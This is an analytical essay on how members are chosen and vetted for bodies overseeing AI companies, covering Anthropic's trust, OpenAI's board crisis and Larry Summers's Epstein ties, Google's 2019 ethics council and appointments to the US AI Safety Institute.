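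In 2023 Anthropic called the trust an experiment and said it was not ready to recommend the arrangement to others. The override exists in case the design goes wrong, and the share of votes it requires rises over time. This is a reasonable safeguard, because trustees who chose their own successors and could never be overruled would answer to no one, and could drift from the trust's purpose or do the job badly. The founders' block of votes also protects the trust from investors who would like Anthropic to release models sooner, since outside shareholders cannot outvote the founders on their own.

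On this evidence, the trust is a fairly strong check on investors and a weak one on the founders. It is also hard to judge what the founders would do in a dispute, because they started the process that selected the current trustees and have had a say in it ever since. The trustees' power will be much more credible once they have elected a director the founders opposed or removed one the founders wanted to keep.

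### OpenAI's empty seats in 2023

The directors of OpenAI's nonprofit, including its chief executive, elected new directors. The board had nine members at the start of 2023 and lost three by July. Reid Hoffman, a co-founder of LinkedIn, left because of his investments in other AI companies. The other two were Shivon Zilis, an executive at Elon Musk's brain-implant company Neuralink, and Will Hurd, a former congressman who was running for president.

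Three of the six who remained worked for OpenAI: Sam Altman, the company's president Greg Brockman and its chief scientist Ilya Sutskever. The other three were Adam D'Angelo, who ran the question-and-answer site Quora, Helen Toner, a researcher at Georgetown University, and the technology entrepreneur Natasha McCauley. They did not manage to replace any of the directors who had left. The New York Times reported in November 2023 that the board had vetted four candidates for one of the seats but could not agree on any of them, and that the stalemate had further divided Altman and Brockman from other members.

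Keach Hagey's biography of Altman, *The Optimist* (2025), gives a fuller account of who backed which candidates. One candidate was Ajeya Cotra, who worked on AI risk at Open Philanthropy, a large funder of AI safety research where Toner had once worked. Hagey attributes much of the delay to Altman and Brockman. Altman's own suggestions included his friend Brian Chesky, the head of Airbnb. Chesky told Hagey that other directors rejected Altman's suggestions because they assumed anyone he named would be loyal to him.

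Directors who suspected that Altman was keeping things from them probably had good reason to be wary of his friends, and he probably had reason to think that another safety specialist from Toner's circle would side with her. Neither side could propose a candidate whom the other would regard as neutral. An appointment needed a simple majority, or four of the six directors, so three on either side could block it indefinitely.

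The empty seats may have made Altman's dismissal possible. On 17 November, Sutskever and the three outside directors dismissed him, their four votes forming a majority of the six-member board. A full board of nine would have required a fifth vote, and nobody knows how three other directors would have voted. The vacancies certainly left fewer people to question how the board was handling the dismissal. The board said that Altman had not been "consistently candid", and an independent review later found that the cause was a breakdown in trust, not a dispute over AI safety, as Stokel-Walker recounts.

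### The negotiated board and the directors of 2024

OpenAI's board took months to choose new directors on its own, but the process took only days once the company was at risk of falling apart. More than 700 of its roughly 770 employees signed a letter threatening to leave for Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor, unless the board resigned and brought Altman back. They also asked for two new independent directors and suggested Bret Taylor, a former co-chief executive of Salesforce, and Hurd, who had left the board that summer.

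Each side gained something from the settlement. Taylor became chair. Larry Summers, a former US Treasury secretary, joined the board and stayed until 2025. D'Angelo kept his seat, although he had voted to dismiss Altman. Toner, McCauley and Sutskever left the board. Altman and Brockman returned to their jobs but not to the board, and Altman agreed to an inquiry into the events that led to his dismissal. Microsoft gained an observer's seat, which it gave up in July 2024.

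Employees and investors were both pressing for Altman's return, so the new board could have been less independent than it was. It excluded Altman and kept one of his opponents. But the people whom the board oversees had named its next chair by threatening to leave en masse. The selectors also had no time for proper vetting. In four or five days, they could do little more than ask a few mutual acquaintances about a candidate and read the press coverage.

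Taylor, Summers and D'Angelo then had to fill the rest of the board. In March 2024 they added Sue Desmond-Hellmann, a former head of the Gates Foundation, Nicole Seligman, a lawyer and former Sony executive, and Fidji Simo, who ran the grocery delivery company Instacart. Altman rejoined the board on the day of their appointment, when OpenAI also announced that the inquiry had finished. Paul Nakasone, a retired general who had led the National Security Agency, joined in June, and the machine-learning professor Zico Kolter joined in August, bringing the board back to nine members.

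The order of these appointments suggests what the directors thought most urgent. Executives and a lawyer joined first, then a security specialist, and finally an AI researcher. For most of that time, no director had a background in AI research, while OpenAI was launching new models and setting up a safety committee. But the board also needed people who knew how boards work, because the directors in 2023 had the formal power to dismiss Altman and could not make his dismissal last.

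Since the restructuring of October 2025, the nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, has been able to appoint and remove every director of the commercial company. Oversight of OpenAI therefore depends on the Foundation's directors, who still choose their own colleagues. Ellen Aprill, a specialist in nonprofit law, told Stokel-Walker that the overlap between the two boards makes it "hard not to be dazzled by the potential for profits". Kolter and Christiano sit only on the Foundation's board.

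### Who proposes, who can block, and what outsiders can check

| | Anthropic's trustees | Directors the trust elects | OpenAI's nonprofit directors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who proposes | Sitting trustees | Trustees | Sitting directors, including the chief executive. In November 2023, employees as well |
| Who can block | A majority of trustees. Management must have its say but has no formal veto | Trustees and, according to Head Topics, the nominating committee for one seat | Half the board, if it votes together |
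| How long seats stayed empty | 18 months before anyone replaced Matheny | More than four months after Kreps left | From early 2023 until the crisis in November |
| What outsiders can check | Names, dates, the method in outline | Names, and usually who elected them | Names and dates. The rejected candidates came out through the press |

People can influence appointments without a formal veto. Nobody at Anthropic outside the trust can legally reject a trustee, but every candidate knows the company's leaders will have an opinion. At OpenAI in 2023, each director had one vote, but Altman's suggestions failed because they came from him. A selector can learn where the power lies by finding out whose objections have ended candidacies. Minutes or a list of dropped candidates, if anyone kept them, would show this.

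Outsiders can learn less about these selections than about the UN panel's, for which the criteria and number of applicants were public. Aprill says it is "really hard to know how well a company is governed" when it does not have to disclose much. When Liddell joined Anthropic's board, Anthropic explained that stockholders and the trust both elect directors without saying which had elected him, and loops had to work out by elimination that he held one of the trust's seats. The share-offering documents have made the voting rules much clearer. What happened at OpenAI became public mainly because it went wrong, through leaks, interviews and court evidence such as McCauley's testimony.

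### Signs that a closed selection is failing

Long vacancies are the easiest sign to spot. They need not mean bad faith, since the people Anthropic wants as trustees have other jobs and cannot own shares in the company. But vacancies do affect who holds power. At Anthropic an empty director's seat moved power towards the chief executive, while at OpenAI three empty seats made it easier to remove the chief executive. A deadline would help. If the selectors had not filled a seat within, say, six months, the choice would pass to someone else, such as a search panel agreed in advance. At OpenAI in 2023 that would have given both camps a reason to compromise, because neither could have been sure of liking the panel's choice.

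Outside deadlines also appear to prompt appointments. Bernanke joined the trust the month after Anthropic confidentially sent regulators its draft papers for the share sale, and Stubbs joined days before the company published them. The timing may be a coincidence, but a company about to face investors' questions has a strong reason to fill vacant seats. Selectors could set themselves a similar deadline without waiting for a stock market listing.

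It is hard to notice that all the candidates come from one circle, because each appointment can look reasonable. Three of Anthropic's first five trustees had careers in similar kinds of charities, and the four directors the trust has appointed have all been business executives. At OpenAI, the two camps each drew on their own friends and colleagues. The simplest test is to record how each person got onto the shortlist. If sitting members or the chief executive suggested every name, the selectors should ask a search firm, or a professional body with no stake in the company, for more names before choosing.

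The last sign is a chief executive who takes part in choosing the people who can dismiss him. Some involvement is unavoidable, and a director who cannot work with management will not learn much. The chief executive can properly tell the selectors what skills the board lacks and warn them about facts they have missed, such as a candidate's work for a competitor. He should do so in writing, so that a later reader can tell a warning from a preference. He should not see the shortlist until the selectors have settled it, because he could otherwise keep a candidate off it by showing displeasure, leaving no record of a veto.

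## Checking a candidate's record

Selectors with a shortlist know mainly what the candidates and their admirers have told them. A background check compares that account with other sources. Selectors are most tempted to skip the check for people they already know, and when sitting members draw up the shortlist, they know most of the people on it. The New Zealand Public Service Commission, which publishes guidance on appointments to that country's public boards, advises selectors to "trust but verify". It warns that well-known candidates may escape a full check and may be surprised when asked to verify their experience.

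### Who runs the check

At a company, the board's nominating committee usually runs the check. Its chair should lead the recruitment, according to the *Director Recruitment Checklist* (2026), a guide for such committees from NACD, the American association of company directors. The committee can have lawyers, a search firm or a private investigator do the searches, but the board should judge the results. Mintz, in *Background checking on board candidates*, argues that the board itself is responsible for confirming a candidate and need not settle for the candidate's information or a search firm's cursory check. A search firm also has an interest in seeing its candidate appointed.

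ICANN, which coordinates the internet's domain names, checks board candidates in two stages because a full check takes too long to run on everyone. According to its *Due Diligence for At-Large Board Candidates*, it searches only public information on the three to seven people on the first slate for a board seat, then makes more detailed enquiries about the one it selects. All the candidates sign a consent form at the start. They may also have to begin requesting their own criminal records then, because often nobody else can. The law in some places, including the EU, requires signed consent before any vetting, as Lagomarsino notes in *Guidance for the board candidate*.

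ICANN saves money by leaving the hardest questions until the selectors have made up their minds, but by then they have a reason to explain away a bad answer. The New Zealand commission prefers to finish the checks before the interviews so that the panel can ask about the findings. For a seat with real power, the full check on the last two or three candidates is probably worth the cost.

### The steps

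Identity and credentials come first because every later search depends on having the right person. An investigator or a member of staff takes the candidate's full name, any former names and date of birth, then asks universities, employers and professional bodies to confirm the degrees, posts and dates on the CV. Confirmation should come from the institution because a certificate supplied by the candidate proves very little. Officials may have to check records in every country where a candidate has lived and worked, as the New Zealand commission notes, and this can be the slowest part.

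Court and regulatory records are best left to an investigator who knows where to find them. ICANN's list includes civil lawsuits, insolvency, financial regulators' registers, disqualification as a company director, and fraud and criminal records. Someone then has to read the documents behind each entry, because a lawsuit records what one side alleged and the defendant may be a stranger with the same name. A lawsuit may even count in a candidate's favour, for example if the candidate is an engineer who reported a safety problem and ended up in court with the employer.

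Someone who knows the candidate's field should search the press and publications, because an investigator without that knowledge may not notice that other researchers have failed to reproduce the candidate's best-known result. The searcher should look for corrections and retractions, and read the local-language press wherever the candidate has worked. Searching for organisations that the candidate or a spouse runs also helps, because a damaging story may name only the organisation.

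Next, the organisation's lawyers send the candidate a questionnaire. Its topics include education, career, past and current board seats, and any relationship or transaction that could affect independence, according to the law firm Bryan Cave Leighton Paisner's advice on joining company boards (2025). Only serious candidates need to fill one in, according to ACC Docket's *All Aboard! Facing the Challenges of Recruiting and Onboarding Directors*. The lawyers compare the answers with what the first three searches found. A wrong date is usually a slip, but a missing directorship or lawsuit needs an explanation.

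A member of the committee should then call the referees, since a former colleague will often be franker with a peer than with a recruiter. Because candidates choose referees who like them, the committee should add some names of its own, such as a person who worked under the candidate, a fellow director, and somebody who lost an argument with them. Questions about incidents, such as "When did she last disagree with a chief executive, and what happened?", work better than questions about character because they are harder to answer with a compliment. Before making any calls, the committee member should ask the candidate which ones could put their current job at risk.

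Finally, the chair asks the candidate in person whether anything would embarrass the organisation if it became public. A vague question is easy to answer with a quick "no", so the chair should follow it with specific ones about private messages, gifts, payments, complaints and friendships with people who later turned out to be criminals. Most private correspondence is not in any database, and the candidate may be the only person who can disclose it. The chair should write down the answer, because if it later proves false, the board will have a much clearer reason to ask the person to leave than an old friendship would provide.

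When there is no time for all these checks, the New Zealand commission tells officials to document what they did and why they hurried. It also lets them appoint candidates with a history abroad on condition that they pass the remaining checks. A company in a crisis could similarly name an interim director and finish the checks within a month.

### Larry Summers at OpenAI

OpenAI chose Larry Summers in a hurry, during the crisis of November 2023. He resigned on 19 November 2025, the week after a congressional committee released his emails with Jeffrey Epstein, as Metz (2025) reported in *Larry Summers steps down from OpenAI board over Epstein ties*.

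Epstein was a financier who pleaded guilty in Florida in 2008 to charges that included soliciting prostitution from a minor. Federal prosecutors charged him with sex trafficking in July 2019, and he died in jail the next month. Appearing in the released files does not show that a person did anything wrong. No survivor has accused Summers of wrongdoing, and no public evidence suggests he took part in Epstein's crimes, according to Hutchinson (2025), *Larry Summers resigns from OpenAI board in wake of Epstein email revelations*.

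Much of Summers's relationship with Epstein was public before OpenAI appointed him. The Nation reported that flight logs listed Summers on Epstein's aircraft once in 1998 and three times during his presidency of Harvard, from 2001 to 2006. It also described a 2011 photograph of the two men at Epstein's house in New York. Harvard's review of its ties to Epstein, published in May 2020, recorded that Summers had set up a research programme in 2003 after a proposal from Epstein and a Harvard mathematician.

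The most important report came in May 2023, six months before the appointment, when The Wall Street Journal found that Summers had scheduled more than a dozen meetings with Epstein between 2013 and 2016, years after Epstein's guilty plea. In April 2014 Summers had asked Epstein for advice on raising $1 million for his wife's online poetry project. The Harvard Crimson, the student newspaper, repeated these findings at the time and quoted Summers's spokesperson, who said he "deeply regrets being in contact with Epstein after his conviction" and had not personally received money from Epstein.

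The emails that Congress released in November 2025 revealed that Summers's contact with Epstein had lasted until the day before Epstein's arrest in July 2019 and was much more personal than earlier reports had suggested. In messages from 2018 and 2019, Summers asked Epstein for advice about a woman he was pursuing, according to a Wall Street Journal article that To Vima republished. By then the scale of Epstein's crimes was becoming widely known. Summers said he was "deeply ashamed" and took full responsibility for continuing the contact.

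Harvard's review of its ties to Jeffrey Epstein shows why selectors should not treat another organisation's inquiry as clearance. The reviewers interviewed more than 40 people and searched more than 250,000 pages, but their subject was donations to Harvard, a visiting fellowship and one research programme, according to the university's letters in Bacow's *Report Regarding Jeffrey Epstein’s Connections to Harvard*. An Epstein foundation had also given $110,000 to the poetry nonprofit. The reviewers mentioned this gift in a footnote but did not examine it, because it was not a gift to Harvard. They named Summers once. The Harvard law professor Lawrence Lessig (2025) accuses the university of leaving Summers out to protect him, and notes that Summers has acknowledged that the reviewers interviewed him. Whatever the reason, a selector who read only that report would have learned very little about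 Summers.

There is no public record of what checks OpenAI made on Summers, if any. It is also unclear whether its directors knew of the Journal's report, whether anyone asked him about Epstein, and whether OpenAI looked into his record during his two years on the board. The best evidence is a text thread from 21 November 2023 between Altman and Microsoft executives, an exhibit in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI. Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, called Summers smart "but so mercurial" and thought him too risky. Altman replied that he would accept Summers, and Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, asked if he could call Summers that evening. In GeekWire's account of the thread, the concern is Summers's temperament, and nobody mentions Epstein or a background check. But Altman was not then a director, and Microsoft was an investor. The directors who had to approve the appointment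 may have made enquiries elsewhere.

### Three ways to miss a problem

The simplest vetting failure is not searching a candidate's record. In November 2023, a search for Summers's and Epstein's names together would have turned up the Journal's findings within minutes. If nobody at OpenAI ran that search, the remedy is a fixed list of searches for every candidate, however eminent.

The selectors may instead have known about the meetings and accepted the risk. That can be a defensible decision. Summers had expressed regret, he had experience and contacts that OpenAI wanted, and the company was close to losing most of its staff. Other organisations also seem to have been comfortable with him, since the New York Times, Bloomberg TV and the Spanish bank Santander all still had working ties with him when the emails came out. Such ties can be falsely reassuring, because each organisation may assume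 that another has checked. Selectors who accept a risk should write down what they found, who accepted the risk and why. How much an association should count against a candidate is a separate judgement, which directors can make only if they have the facts.

The third possibility is that no search could have found the facts. Nobody vetting Summers in 2023 could have read his messages of 2018 and 2019, which were in Epstein's private correspondence. But Summers knew about them. The public record already showed that he had kept meeting Epstein after the guilty plea, so it was natural to ask him when the contact had ended and what it had been about. Asking would have taken a few minutes. We can't know how he would have answered, but OpenAI would at least have had a statement to compare with the emails two years later.

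On this evidence, OpenAI either missed the meetings of 2013 to 2016 or accepted them, and it could not have found the later emails without Summers's help.

### Light and deep checks compared

Suppose several organisations are considering 200 candidates between them, 6 of whom have a serious hidden problem, such as a false degree or a history of harassing staff. All figures in this example are invented. A light check is an hour of searching online. It finds a third of the serious problems and wrongly raises a concern about 2% of sound candidates. A deep check takes 30 hours and includes all the steps above. It finds five-sixths of the problems but raises a concern about 10% of sound candidates, because searching more sources turns up more namesakes, dismissed lawsuits and former colleagues with a grudge.

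| | Light check | Deep check |
|---|---|---|
| Hours for all 200 candidates | 200 | 6,000 |
| Serious problems found, out of 6 | 2 | 5 |
| Serious problems missed | 4 | 1 |
| Sound candidates flagged, out of 194 | about 4 | about 19 |
| Chance that a flagged candidate has a serious problem | about 34% | about 20% |
| Chance that a candidate who passes has one | about 2% | about 0.6% |

Before any check, the chance that a given candidate has a serious problem is 3%. A clean result from the light check lowers it only to 2%, so it is very weak evidence that the candidate has no serious problem. The gap between the light and deep checks grows with the size of the board. If nine directors had all passed only the light check, the chance that at least one had a serious problem would be about 17%, compared with 5% if they had all passed the deep check.

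About four in five of the people the deep check flags are sound, so selectors who rejected everyone with a flag would lose 19 good candidates to exclude 5 bad ones. They would be especially likely to lose people with common names, people who have lived in many countries and people who once challenged an employer. For a body meant to stand up to a company, the last group may include some of the best candidates. Selectors should therefore talk to a flagged candidate before deciding.

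Running the deep check on all 200 candidates would take one person about three years. A better plan is to run the light check on everyone, choose ten finalists on merit and run the deep check on those ten. That takes 500 hours, and every appointee still goes through the full check. Running the deep check only on people flagged by the light check would miss 4 of the 6 problem candidates.

Searching for a candidate's name in the Epstein files can raise a false alarm. More than one in eight people who served on the boards of S&P 500 companies between 2006 and 2026 appear in the files, according to The Irish Times' *Epstein links to corporate America are even wider than investors realise* (2026). A selector who rejected them all would lose a large share of America's most experienced directors. In *Him Too?*, Gertsberg, Pagel and Volkova (2026) searched the files for 92,698 names of chief executives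 and directors of American public companies, then used a language model to separate real contact from incidental mentions. They found frequent contact for 841 directors, fewer than one in a hundred of the names (Pagel, 2026, *Businesses with ties to Jeffrey Epstein saw norms, share prices suffer*).

There is little evidence on how often checks change a decision. In *Survey Results*, a small 2011 poll of companies that ran background checks on director candidates, ten of 13 used an outside party such as an investigator, and nine looked into the candidate's personal life. Twelve companies answered whether they had ever dropped a nominee because of what a check found, and none had. Perhaps people with something to hide withdraw once they see the consent form, or perhaps the checks were too light to find much. If those 12 companies had each checked ten nominees at the invented rates above, they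 would have found only one serious problem in total.

### Repeat checks and asking a member to leave

A check covers only the records that exist at the time. The New Zealand commission says that a reappointment may need a new check. For Anthropic's trustees, the yearly renewal of their terms is a natural time to do one. Organisations should also repeat the check when a member takes on more sensitive work or when a large set of new records comes out.

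The Epstein files led many boards to check the records of people connected to their companies. Nell Minow, a specialist in corporate governance, said in February 2026 that every public company board in America was probably searching the files for such people, according to Newsmax's *Epstein 'Third Rail' Puts More CEOs at Risk* (2026). Boards could not have relied on the press, which Pagel found had named fewer than one in four of the connected companies. Smaller organisations struggled with the volume of more than three million pages, and some charities were short of resources for the search, according to Foley & Lardner's *Epstein Files Highlight Reputational and Legal Risks of Problematic Benefactors*. The law firm advises charities to have a plan and outside help ready before the next release.

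A board needs to agree on its test before it repeats a check. Common Sense Media, an American nonprofit that works on children's online safety, reviewed references to its board members in the Epstein files and told reporters that it had "no concerns about these individuals", according to Fox News' *Child safety nonprofit founded by Steyer's brother has multiple Epstein ties*. That may well be right, but readers can't tell from the statement what would have concerned it. A board that sets its test after reading the files will find it hard not to fit the test to people it likes.

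Harvard had already done its own check, but it began a new investigation after the emails came out. In February 2026, Summers stepped down as co-director of a research centre in connection with that investigation and announced that he would retire as a professor (Egan, 2026, *Larry Summers to retire from Harvard amid Epstein scandal*).

Who can make a member leave depends on the seat. Whoever elects a company's directors, such as the stockholders or Anthropic's trustees, can usually remove them, while the other directors can usually only ask them to resign. An organisation can normally end an adviser's role at any time. At the OpenAI Foundation, whose directors choose one another, pressure to leave has to come mainly from fellow directors. OpenAI said that Summers had "decided to resign" and that it respected his decision, but did not say whether anyone had asked him to.

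The appointment letter is the best place to settle these matters, because nobody is under suspicion yet. It can require members to tell the chair if their answers to the questionnaire or to the chair's questions change. It can also name the person who will review new information, and a substitute in case the information concerns the chair. A member under review should stay away from meetings, see the material about them and have a chance to reply before colleagues ask them to resign. Summers left OpenAI's board two days after his public apology, which is too little time for a board to write such a procedure.

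## When views and associations should count against a candidate

Checks may reveal that a candidate belongs to a movement, runs a controversial organisation or, like Larry Summers, kept up a friendship that looks bad. Selectors then have to decide how much this should count. Two disputed appointments ended very differently. In 2019 Google put the president of a conservative think tank on an AI ethics council, then abolished the council nine days later. In 2024 the US government gave Paul Christiano a senior safety post despite reported objections to his links with effective altruism, and he was still advising the same agency two years later.

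### Google's council of 2019

On 26 March 2019, Kent Walker, who ran global affairs at Google, introduced the company's Advanced Technology External Advisory Council in *An external advisory council to help advance the responsible development of AI* (Walker, 2019). He wanted its members to discuss the hardest questions under Google's AI Principles, such as facial recognition and fairness in machine learning, but Google gave them no power to stop a product. They would meet four times in 2019, starting in April, and Google planned to publish a report on the discussions.

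Google had written the principles in 2018 after its employees forced it to retreat from a military contract, as Time recalled. Under that contract, its software analysed drone video for the Pentagon. Many of the people who read Walker's announcement therefore cared about AI ethics and had already made the company change course once.

Five of the council's eight members were academics: Alessandro Acquisti of Carnegie Mellon, who studies privacy; Bubacarr Bah, a mathematician in South Africa; De Kai, a Hong Kong specialist in language processing; Joanna Bryson of the University of Bath, who works on AI ethics; and Luciano Floridi, an Oxford philosopher. William Burns, a former US deputy secretary of state, ran the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace. Dyan Gibbens ran Trumbull, which develops autonomous systems for the defence industry. Kay Coles James was president of the Heritage Foundation,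 a conservative think tank.

James drew most of the anger. In an open letter, Google employees described her views as "vocally anti-trans, anti-LGBTQ, and anti-immigrant", Fortune (2019) reported. She had called transgender women "biological males", according to Business Insider. *Google employees are lining up to trash Google’s AI ethics council* (MIT Technology Review, 2019) reported that the think tank she led opposed regulating carbon emissions, took a hard line on immigration and had argued against legal protections for gay and transgender people. It also noted that some AI systems misidentify transgender people. Walker had listed facial recognition among the council's topics, so the complaint was partly about the council's own subject matter.

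Critics objected to Gibbens because she ran a defence contractor. Thousands of employees had protested against Google's work on military drones, and the company had now asked her for ethical advice. But the petition asked only for James's removal.

On 30 March Acquisti announced that he would not take up his seat because he did not think the council was "the right forum for me to engage in this important work". He declined to explain further. The timing suggests that James's appointment was the reason, and the petitioners assumed it was, but he did not say so.

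The petition went public on 1 April, and by that evening 855 Google employees and 143 other people had signed it. The final count was 2,476 employees, according to Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Letter from Google employees calling for the removal of Kay Cole James* (2019), and Common Dreams (2019) counted more than 300 outside signatories. On 4 April Google ended the council, saying it could not work as intended "in the current environment".

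### Google's reason, James's reply and the experts' advice

Walker's announcement gave no selection criteria, so the reported reason for choosing James comes from her opponents. The petitioners wrote that the person who took credit for her appointment had defended it as a way to ensure "diversity of thought" (reprinted in Boing Boing, 2019). MIT Technology Review suggested that Google may also have wanted to appease its right-wing critics. Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, met President Trump at about the time of the announcement, and Trump tweeted afterwards that they had discussed "political fairness". No public evidence connects the meeting to the appointment, although a company could easily want both a wider range of opinion and better relations with Washington.

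In *Guest columnist*, a reprint of her newspaper reply, James (2019) explained that she had accepted to offer a conservative leader's perspective and to test her thinking against people who might disagree. She also accused the employees of name-calling and false accusations. At 12, she was one of about two dozen black children who integrated a white school in Virginia, where other pupils stuck pins in her and pushed her down the stairs. The employees' hostility reminded her of that intolerance, according to the extract in the Heritage Foundation's *Google Caves to the Intolerant Left, Betraying Its Own Ideals*.

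In the Heritage Foundation's *If Google Had Listened to a Conservative* (2019), James's colleague who ran its technology centre also accused the petitioners of grossly misrepresenting her. James's experience of racism is a good reason to doubt that she was indifferent to discrimination, but it does not settle whether transgender people could expect a fair hearing from her, which was the employees' main worry.

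She had some support on the council. O'Brien and Lerman report in *Tech Giants' Initiatives to Address AI Ethics Concerns Under Scrutiny* that Bryson, a self-described liberal, thought political diversity on the panel made sense and intended to stay.

Afterwards, a dozen specialists gave their views on what Google should have done in MIT Technology Review's *Hey Google, sorry you lost your ethics council*. Several wanted Google to explain how it chose members. Irina Raicu, who directs an internet ethics programme at Santa Clara University, thought the discussion might have gone differently if Google had published its criteria. She also doubted that four meetings a year could affect products that engineers change constantly. Evan Selinger, a philosopher, wanted the group to have clear powers as well as an advisory role, and Sam Gregory, of the human rights organisation Witness, wanted it to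 be able to refuse projects.

Ellen Pao, the founder of the diversity group Project Include, called it a huge mistake not to tell members who they would be serving with. This is probably the easiest lesson to apply. If Google had sent all eight people the full list a week earlier, Acquisti could have declined in private, and Google would have learned that at least one respected member was uneasy.

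The experts agreed less about who should serve. Gregory would have excluded anyone with a record of discriminatory conduct. Patrick Lin, who directs an ethics research group at Cal Poly, complained that only one of the eight members was a philosopher and compared this to a legal council with one lawyer. Joy Buolamwini, founder of the Algorithmic Justice League, wanted members with direct experience of AI's harms. None of the dozen experts defended the choice of James, so their comments are a poor guide to how conservatives saw it.

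Google could have kept James and defended its reasons, or removed her and kept the other six members. By ending the council, it avoided saying whether her views disqualified her, but it lost the advice of people to whom almost nobody objected. Selectors should decide before an announcement whether they would defend each candidate under pressure. If they would not, withholding the offer is kinder to everyone, including the candidate.

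### The objections to Paul Christiano

Critics of effective altruism, the movement concerned with how to do the most good, think its members worry too much about a future AI catastrophe and too little about present harms, such as biased software and misinformation. The movement's reputation also suffered when one of its best-known donors, Sam Bankman-Fried, went to prison for fraud at his cryptocurrency exchange, FTX.

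In March 2024 VentureBeat reported that staff at the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) had threatened to resign over Paul Christiano's expected appointment to NIST's new US AI Safety Institute. They reportedly feared that his association with effective altruism could compromise the institute's objectivity. According to one source, managers had rushed him through the hiring process without telling anyone. The choice reportedly came directly from Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo.

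The public evidence for a staff revolt is thin. It consists of two anonymous sources with "direct knowledge of the situation", whom VentureBeat did not identify as NIST employees, and VentureBeat named nobody who had threatened to resign. When Ars Technica covered the appointment in April, in a story reposted on Slashdot as *Feds Appoint 'AI Doomer' To Run US AI Safety Institute*, its reporter still described the staff opposition as rumour. Some scientists may well have been angry, but outsiders can't tell how many.

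The concern about secrecy had some independent support. In December 2023, members of the House science committee from both parties had criticised NIST for not being transparent about planned research grants connected to the institute. One possible recipient was the RAND Corporation, which had links to effective altruism. The lawmakers were objecting to the handling of grants, not to Christiano, but their letter helps explain why employees might have distrusted a hurried appointment.

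Raimondo's department defended its new leaders as "the best in their fields". Christiano had led alignment research at OpenAI and helped develop reinforcement learning from human feedback, a method of training models on people's judgements of their answers. He had also started a programme of outside safety tests for advanced models. The institute's main job was to build such tests, so few people were better qualified.

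Divyansh Kaushik, of the Federation of American Scientists, gave VentureBeat a more cautious defence of Christiano's appointment. President Biden's executive order required NIST to look at risks including chemical, biological and nuclear weapons, and Kaushik thought Christiano "extremely qualified" for that work. He welcomed quick hiring because the order set tight deadlines, but he understood why scientists who measure things carefully might be nervous about a programme to evaluate hypothetical risks. He hoped Raimondo would reconsider if the appointment drove out NIST's best scientists.

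Raimondo went ahead and announced Christiano as head of AI safety alongside several other leaders, including Rob Reich, a Stanford political theorist, and Mark Latonero, a specialist in technology and human rights. Appointing people with different concerns answers part of the objection, because no one person's priorities then determine what the institute works on.

### Collin Burns and the ties to Anthropic

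VentureBeat reported no objection to Christiano's seat on Anthropic's trust or his past job at OpenAI. Two years later, Collin Burns lost the directorship of CAISI, the successor to the US AI Safety Institute, apparently because of a tie to an AI company.

Accounts of how Burns left differ slightly. According to Mitchell, the Commerce Department selected Chris Fall, a former head of science at the Department of Energy, while Burns was still onboarding. The department pushed Burns out after four days over his ties to Anthropic, without a detailed public explanation, according to The Next Web's *Head of America’s AI safety agency resigns after three months*. MeriTalk, citing the Washington Post, reported that he was asked to resign.

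It seems likelier that the White House objected to Anthropic in particular than to company ties in general. Burns had also worked for OpenAI, and there is no sign in these accounts that this counted against him, although the centre tests both companies' models. Anthropic was in a dispute with the government at the time. It had refused the Pentagon unrestricted use of its technology, and Pete Hegseth, who ran the department, had declared the company a "supply chain risk". Concern about company ties can still be neutral, since a director who had just left Anthropic would be judging his former colleagues' work. Christiano's links to OpenAI led to recusals and not to his removal.

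If the department wanted a neutral rule, it could have written one before approaching anybody, such as barring anyone who had worked in the previous two years for a company the centre tests. That rule would have excluded Burns fairly, along with many other well-qualified people. Removing him after the offer taught future candidates only that the government might hold a past employer against them if it later fell out with that employer.

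His successor, Fall, resigned in July after about three months, and a Commerce official said the appointment had always been temporary, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). The centre, which has since changed its name again, still had no permanent head in early November, according to Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety* (2026). Two former officials told the news agency that the centre's leaders had been asked to report informally to a White House office. Critics feared that officials could soften the centre's findings to suit the industry. Some of them might have had the same worry about a former Anthropic researcher, but a director's old job threatens the centre's independence less than the government's power to dismiss the director within days.

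### Guilt by association and complicity

Many people think selectors should judge candidates only on their own conduct, because candidates cannot control what their friends, colleagues or fellow members do, and it seems unfair to make them answer for it. The US Supreme Court took up this point in *Elfbrandt v. Russell* (1966), when it struck down a Cold War loyalty oath in Arizona that exposed public employees to prosecution if they knowingly belonged to certain subversive groups. The majority reasoned that people who join a group without sharing its unlawful aims or taking part in its unlawful acts pose no threat as public employees.

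Turning a candidate down for a seat is not a punishment, since nobody has a right to advise Google. Selectors can properly reject someone on evidence that would not convict them in court. But AI safety is a small field, and if every employer in it refused members of one movement, the refusals together would amount to a penalty for joining.

An association may be evidence about a candidate. In an invented example, 40 of 100 qualified candidates belong to a movement, and selectors worry about people who would neglect everyday harms such as biased software. Of the 40 members, 24 would neglect them, as would 12 of the 60 non-members. Learning that a candidate is a member therefore raises the chance that they have this fault from 36% to 60%. But selectors who rejected every member would lose 16 people without the fault and could still appoint one of the 12 non-members who have it.

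Evidence from a candidate's associations also loses most of its value once selectors know what the candidate thinks. Christiano had published his views in unusual detail, including a 2023 post that put the chance of an AI takeover at 22%. Anyone who feared that he took such risks too seriously could read his reasoning and ask him what share of the institute's work should address them. They would then have learned very little more from his membership of a movement.

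Philosophers call a stronger kind of tie complicity, in which a person shares responsibility for what others do. In *Complicity* (2000), Christopher Kutz argues that people are accountable for a group's wrong when they intentionally take part in it, even if their own contribution makes no difference. He discusses the bombing of Dresden, where the city would still have burned if any single aircrew had not taken part. In *On Complicity and Compromise* (2013), Chiara Lepora and Robert Goodin argue that complicity requires contributing to the wrong, and they distinguish it from merely consorting with a wrongdoer. How much blame a contribution carries depends on factors such as what the person knew, how central the contribution was and how far they shared the wrongdoer's purpose.

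On either account, "guilt by association" misdescribes the case against James. The employees objected to her own statements and to the policies of an organisation she led. Whether those policies were wrong is a political question, but she contributed to them and shared their purpose. Her defenders needed to argue that her views were acceptable or that they did not matter for the seat.

The description fits parts of the case against Christiano much better. Nothing suggests that he knew of or contributed to Bankman-Fried's fraud, so mentioning FTX does not strengthen the case against him. The concern that he would pay too little attention to present-day harms was about his own priorities, and his critics could have raised it without mentioning the movement.

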